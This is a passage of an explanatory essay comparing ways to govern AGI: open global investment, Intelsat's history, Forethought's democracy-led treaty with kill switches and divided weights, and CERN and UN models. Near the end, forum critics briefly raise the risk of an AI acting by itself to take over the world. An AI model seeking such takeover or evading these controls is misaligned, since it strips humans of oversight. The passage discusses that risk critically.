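Even if each share carried one vote, fund managers would hold many of the votes. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. Bostrom compares them to elected representatives, who also act for others. The comparison is weak, since savers usually choose a fund for its cost and returns, and people without savings have no say in who runs the fund.

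A host government can also deny foreign shareholders access to a company's models without taking their shares. In June 2026 the US government banned foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newer, more powerful models, and the company withdrew them, according to Mint's *Anthropic pulls new AI models. What it means for an IPO*. Singapore, Abu Dhabi and Qatar had all invested in Anthropic through state funds, but their shares gave them no power to stop the ban.

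Bostrom argues that property rights would still protect foreigners better than a treaty. Congress can override a treaty with a later law, which leaves the other countries with no remedy in American courts. But the constitutional right to compensation for seized property extends to foreign shareholders, who can sue for the money.

One of his examples of a broken treaty is the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, which guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux. After prospectors found gold, the US military seized the land. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million in compensation. The Sioux want the land back and have never accepted the money, which has grown to around $2 billion.

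Foreign owners of AGI Corp could be in a similar position. If Washington seized the company and paid them in full, they would get dollars but lose their stake in AGI. Owners from a rival country might not be paid at all. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves, and they could also freeze Chinese shares in a crisis over Taiwan. Open global investment may therefore be a good way to share the profits of AGI in peacetime, but it gives other countries little protection against a host country that wants to use AGI against them.

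### How the United States shared satellites

Governments have jointly owned an important commercial technology before. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, examines Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which built the first global satellite communications network.

In April 1961, two days after a Soviet cosmonaut became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how America could win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global satellite network, and Kennedy announced both in May. America was already ahead in communications satellites, so the network seemed likely to bring a quick victory. It would also carry American culture to developing countries that the US government didn't want to lose to communism.

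In 1962 the US Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build a satellite network with other nations. The president appointed three of its 15 directors. The government expected that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly. AT&T's satellites would have needed expensive ground stations, and the company had little reason to serve poor countries, since most calls ran between America and Europe.

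The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in August 1964. Members put up the capital, and their votes depended on how much they were expected to use the satellites. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, partly because the formula counted long-distance domestic calls to places such as Hawaii. New members could reduce its share, but never below 50.5%.

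The other members still had some power. On 14 kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If members were deadlocked after 60 days over certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, most votes were unanimous.

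COMSAT managed the network and hired other companies to build it. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the network reached every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The 1964 agreement was temporary. The Americans accepted this to get started quickly, and expected to lose influence later. New terms that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%, regardless of how much the country used the satellites, and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. Regional satellite systems and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business. After the Cold War, the United States also had less reason to use satellites to win over developing countries, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

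### Whether AGI could follow the same path

MacAskill and Hadshar find this history encouraging. The United States could have built the network alone, and its allies put no serious pressure on it to share, but it shared because it expected to gain more that way. The project also changed the technology, because the government insisted on satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, which suited poorer countries better than AT&T's design. A shared AGI project might likewise favour safer and more useful kinds of AI.

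America's allies have more to bargain with now than they did in the 1960s, when the United States had the best satellites and all the West's rockets. American AI developers today depend on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips.

Sharing the civilian satellite network gave away little because armed forces built separate systems for their secrets. AGI's civilian and military uses would be much harder to separate, so Congress would be less willing to share the technology.

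Copying Intelsat's temporary terms also poses a problem. The United States gave up its majority after rivals had begun to catch up, but an intelligence explosion could leave it far stronger when the time came to renegotiate. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that it might then refuse to give up control.

### A project led by democracies

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns these ideas into a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip industry. The project would pay one or more companies to build AGI, and members would agree not to train powerful models outside it without permission.

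| Owner | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a project in which companies and individuals could earn profits but not vote. The United States could make most decisions alone, but major ones, such as what values to give the AI or when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The aim is to give other countries real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs everything else.

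The requirement for founders to agree may matter more than the requirement for two-thirds of the votes. If only the founders voted, the United States would have 52 of the 67 votes, or 78%, and could meet the vote requirement alone. It would still need five of the other eight founders to agree, so any four of them could block it. But the other founders couldn't make the project do anything that the United States opposed.

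The nine founders have just over 9% of the world's population. If everyone in those countries had equal influence and no one else had any, the Gini coefficient for influence would be about 0.91, close to Bostrom's estimate for world share ownership. Weighting the founders' votes as the treaty does raises it to about 0.94.

Forethought limits the leadership to democracies partly because it thinks America would never accept a global vote. In a separate note, it cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be good for their country, compared with only 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. Forethought also wants fixed votes, because AGI might let a country multiply its population, perhaps with digital citizens, and take over any system that allocates votes by population.

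To stop America from taking over the project, Forethought would put half of the data centres in other founding countries and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. If the technology allows, each country would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine countries would have to agree to unlock them. But a model normally has to be unlocked to run, so a government that seized a working data centre might find a usable copy.

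The arrangement would last until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. Five years is a long time if AI improves as fast as Forethought fears, and American leaders would be strongly tempted not to leave.

Countries outside the group would receive benefits if they didn't train powerful models or attack members. They would share 10% of the ownership, half divided equally among them and half by population. They could also buy access to some models, and members would promise not to use AI to violate outside countries' sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all trade related to AI. Forethought would invite China to join. To make that easier, its proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite Taiwan's importance for chips.

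Forethought thinks America might agree to an international project in order to share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its chip supply. The other founders could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines or sell them to China. Forethought admits that these threats seem unlikely today, but governments that expected an intelligence explosion might take much bigger risks. Forethought favours an international project only tentatively. It published the design as work in progress and has no current plans to develop it further.

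### CERN and the United Nations

Other proposals are modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European governments founded it in 1954. Its members pay roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote on the council, so no country controls it.

CERN works well partly because it has few secrets worth stealing. Its founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. Bostrom points out that an AGI laboratory with staff from many countries, perhaps with diplomatic protection, would be very hard to secure against spies. The laboratory would also need far more money than CERN, which spends less than $2 billion a year. CERN also moves slowly. It approved its largest particle collider in 1994 and switched it on in 2008.

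A United Nations project could give almost every country a say, including China, so it would have the strongest claim to act for humanity. Forethought expects such a project to involve more concessions to authoritarian governments and to risk deadlock in the Security Council, where five countries have a veto. The Baruch Plan failed in the UN even when only one country had nuclear weapons. The UN's advisory body on AI proposed more modest steps in its 2024 report, such as a scientific panel and help for countries with less expertise.

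### Comparing the models

| Model | Speed and feasibility | Security | Protection against seizure | What excluded countries receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Quick, because the companies exist and investors like it | As good as the company's, with help from its host | Compensation in court, and some assets abroad | The chance to buy shares and products |
| Forethought's project | Perhaps two years; needs American consent | Could be strong, but nine governments could leak | Kill switches and divided weights | Profits, access and promises, if they follow the rules |
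| CERN for AGI | Slow; governments must pay for it | Weak if it hires from many countries | Equal votes, but the data centres are still on someone's soil | Whatever members choose to publish |
| United Nations project | Slowest and least likely | Weakest, with staff from nearly 200 countries | Depends on where the data centres are | Few countries would be excluded |

Speed matters more for AGI than it did for satellites. Intelsat took two years to get from the American law to its founding agreement, which MacAskill and Hadshar consider fast. If the recent rate METR measured continued, the coding tasks that AI can complete would become more than a hundred times longer in two years.

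The quickest model, open global investment, would do little to alter the balance of power, because a company would hold the weights and remain under its host country's authority. Forethought's design would do more, because other governments could physically interrupt the project. But America is least likely to accept such limits when it is confident of winning alone, which is also when other countries would most need them. None of the models would stop a country that didn't join from building its own AGI, unless members enforced a ban.

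### Criticisms of open global investment

Readers raised several objections when Bostrom's paper appeared on the forum LessWrong. Wei Dai, who had declined an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, objected that the model would legitimise a vast windfall for founders and early investors, who in his view had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom answered that society shouldn't retroactively confiscate money that people had made under the existing rules. He said governments could still tax it heavily, for example with an extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion, but that taxes of nearly 100% would amount to seizure and so break the model.

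Another reader argued that under President Trump the US government couldn't credibly guarantee anything. Bostrom called this an overstatement, noting that foreigners still wanted American assets and that the interest rate on 30-year government bonds was not high by historical standards. That is decent evidence that investors expect America to pay its debts, but much weaker evidence that they expect access to its best AI. The ban of June 2026 has since made that access doubtful.

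A third objection was that the model wouldn't work in China, where property rights are weaker and the Communist Party can interfere in companies. Bostrom replied that a Chinese company would count as an example of his model only if foreign investors could trust their rights there. He said China's system therefore makes the model less likely to exist there, but not less desirable. His reply is logically sound, but it leaves the model of little use if a Chinese company develops AGI first.

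Other readers objected that Bostrom's model does not address the risk of a company, or an AI acting by itself, trying to take over the world. Bostrom said that every model has this problem, and that his at least requires both the company and its host country to approve a dangerous step. A researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, disagreed that every model has the problem, because an international halt would stop anyone from building such an AI. Bostrom accepts that people who want to stop AGI should choose a different model, but he thinks developers are more likely to solve alignment than governments are to agree on a shutdown.

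Bostrom intends open global investment only for the years before superintelligence, after which people could design something better with AI's help. One critic feared that the arrangement would become permanent, because the owners of history's most powerful company could block any later reform. Intelsat's founding agreement obliged its members to negotiate new terms, but nothing in Bostrom's model would oblige AGI Corp's shareholders to give up their votes.
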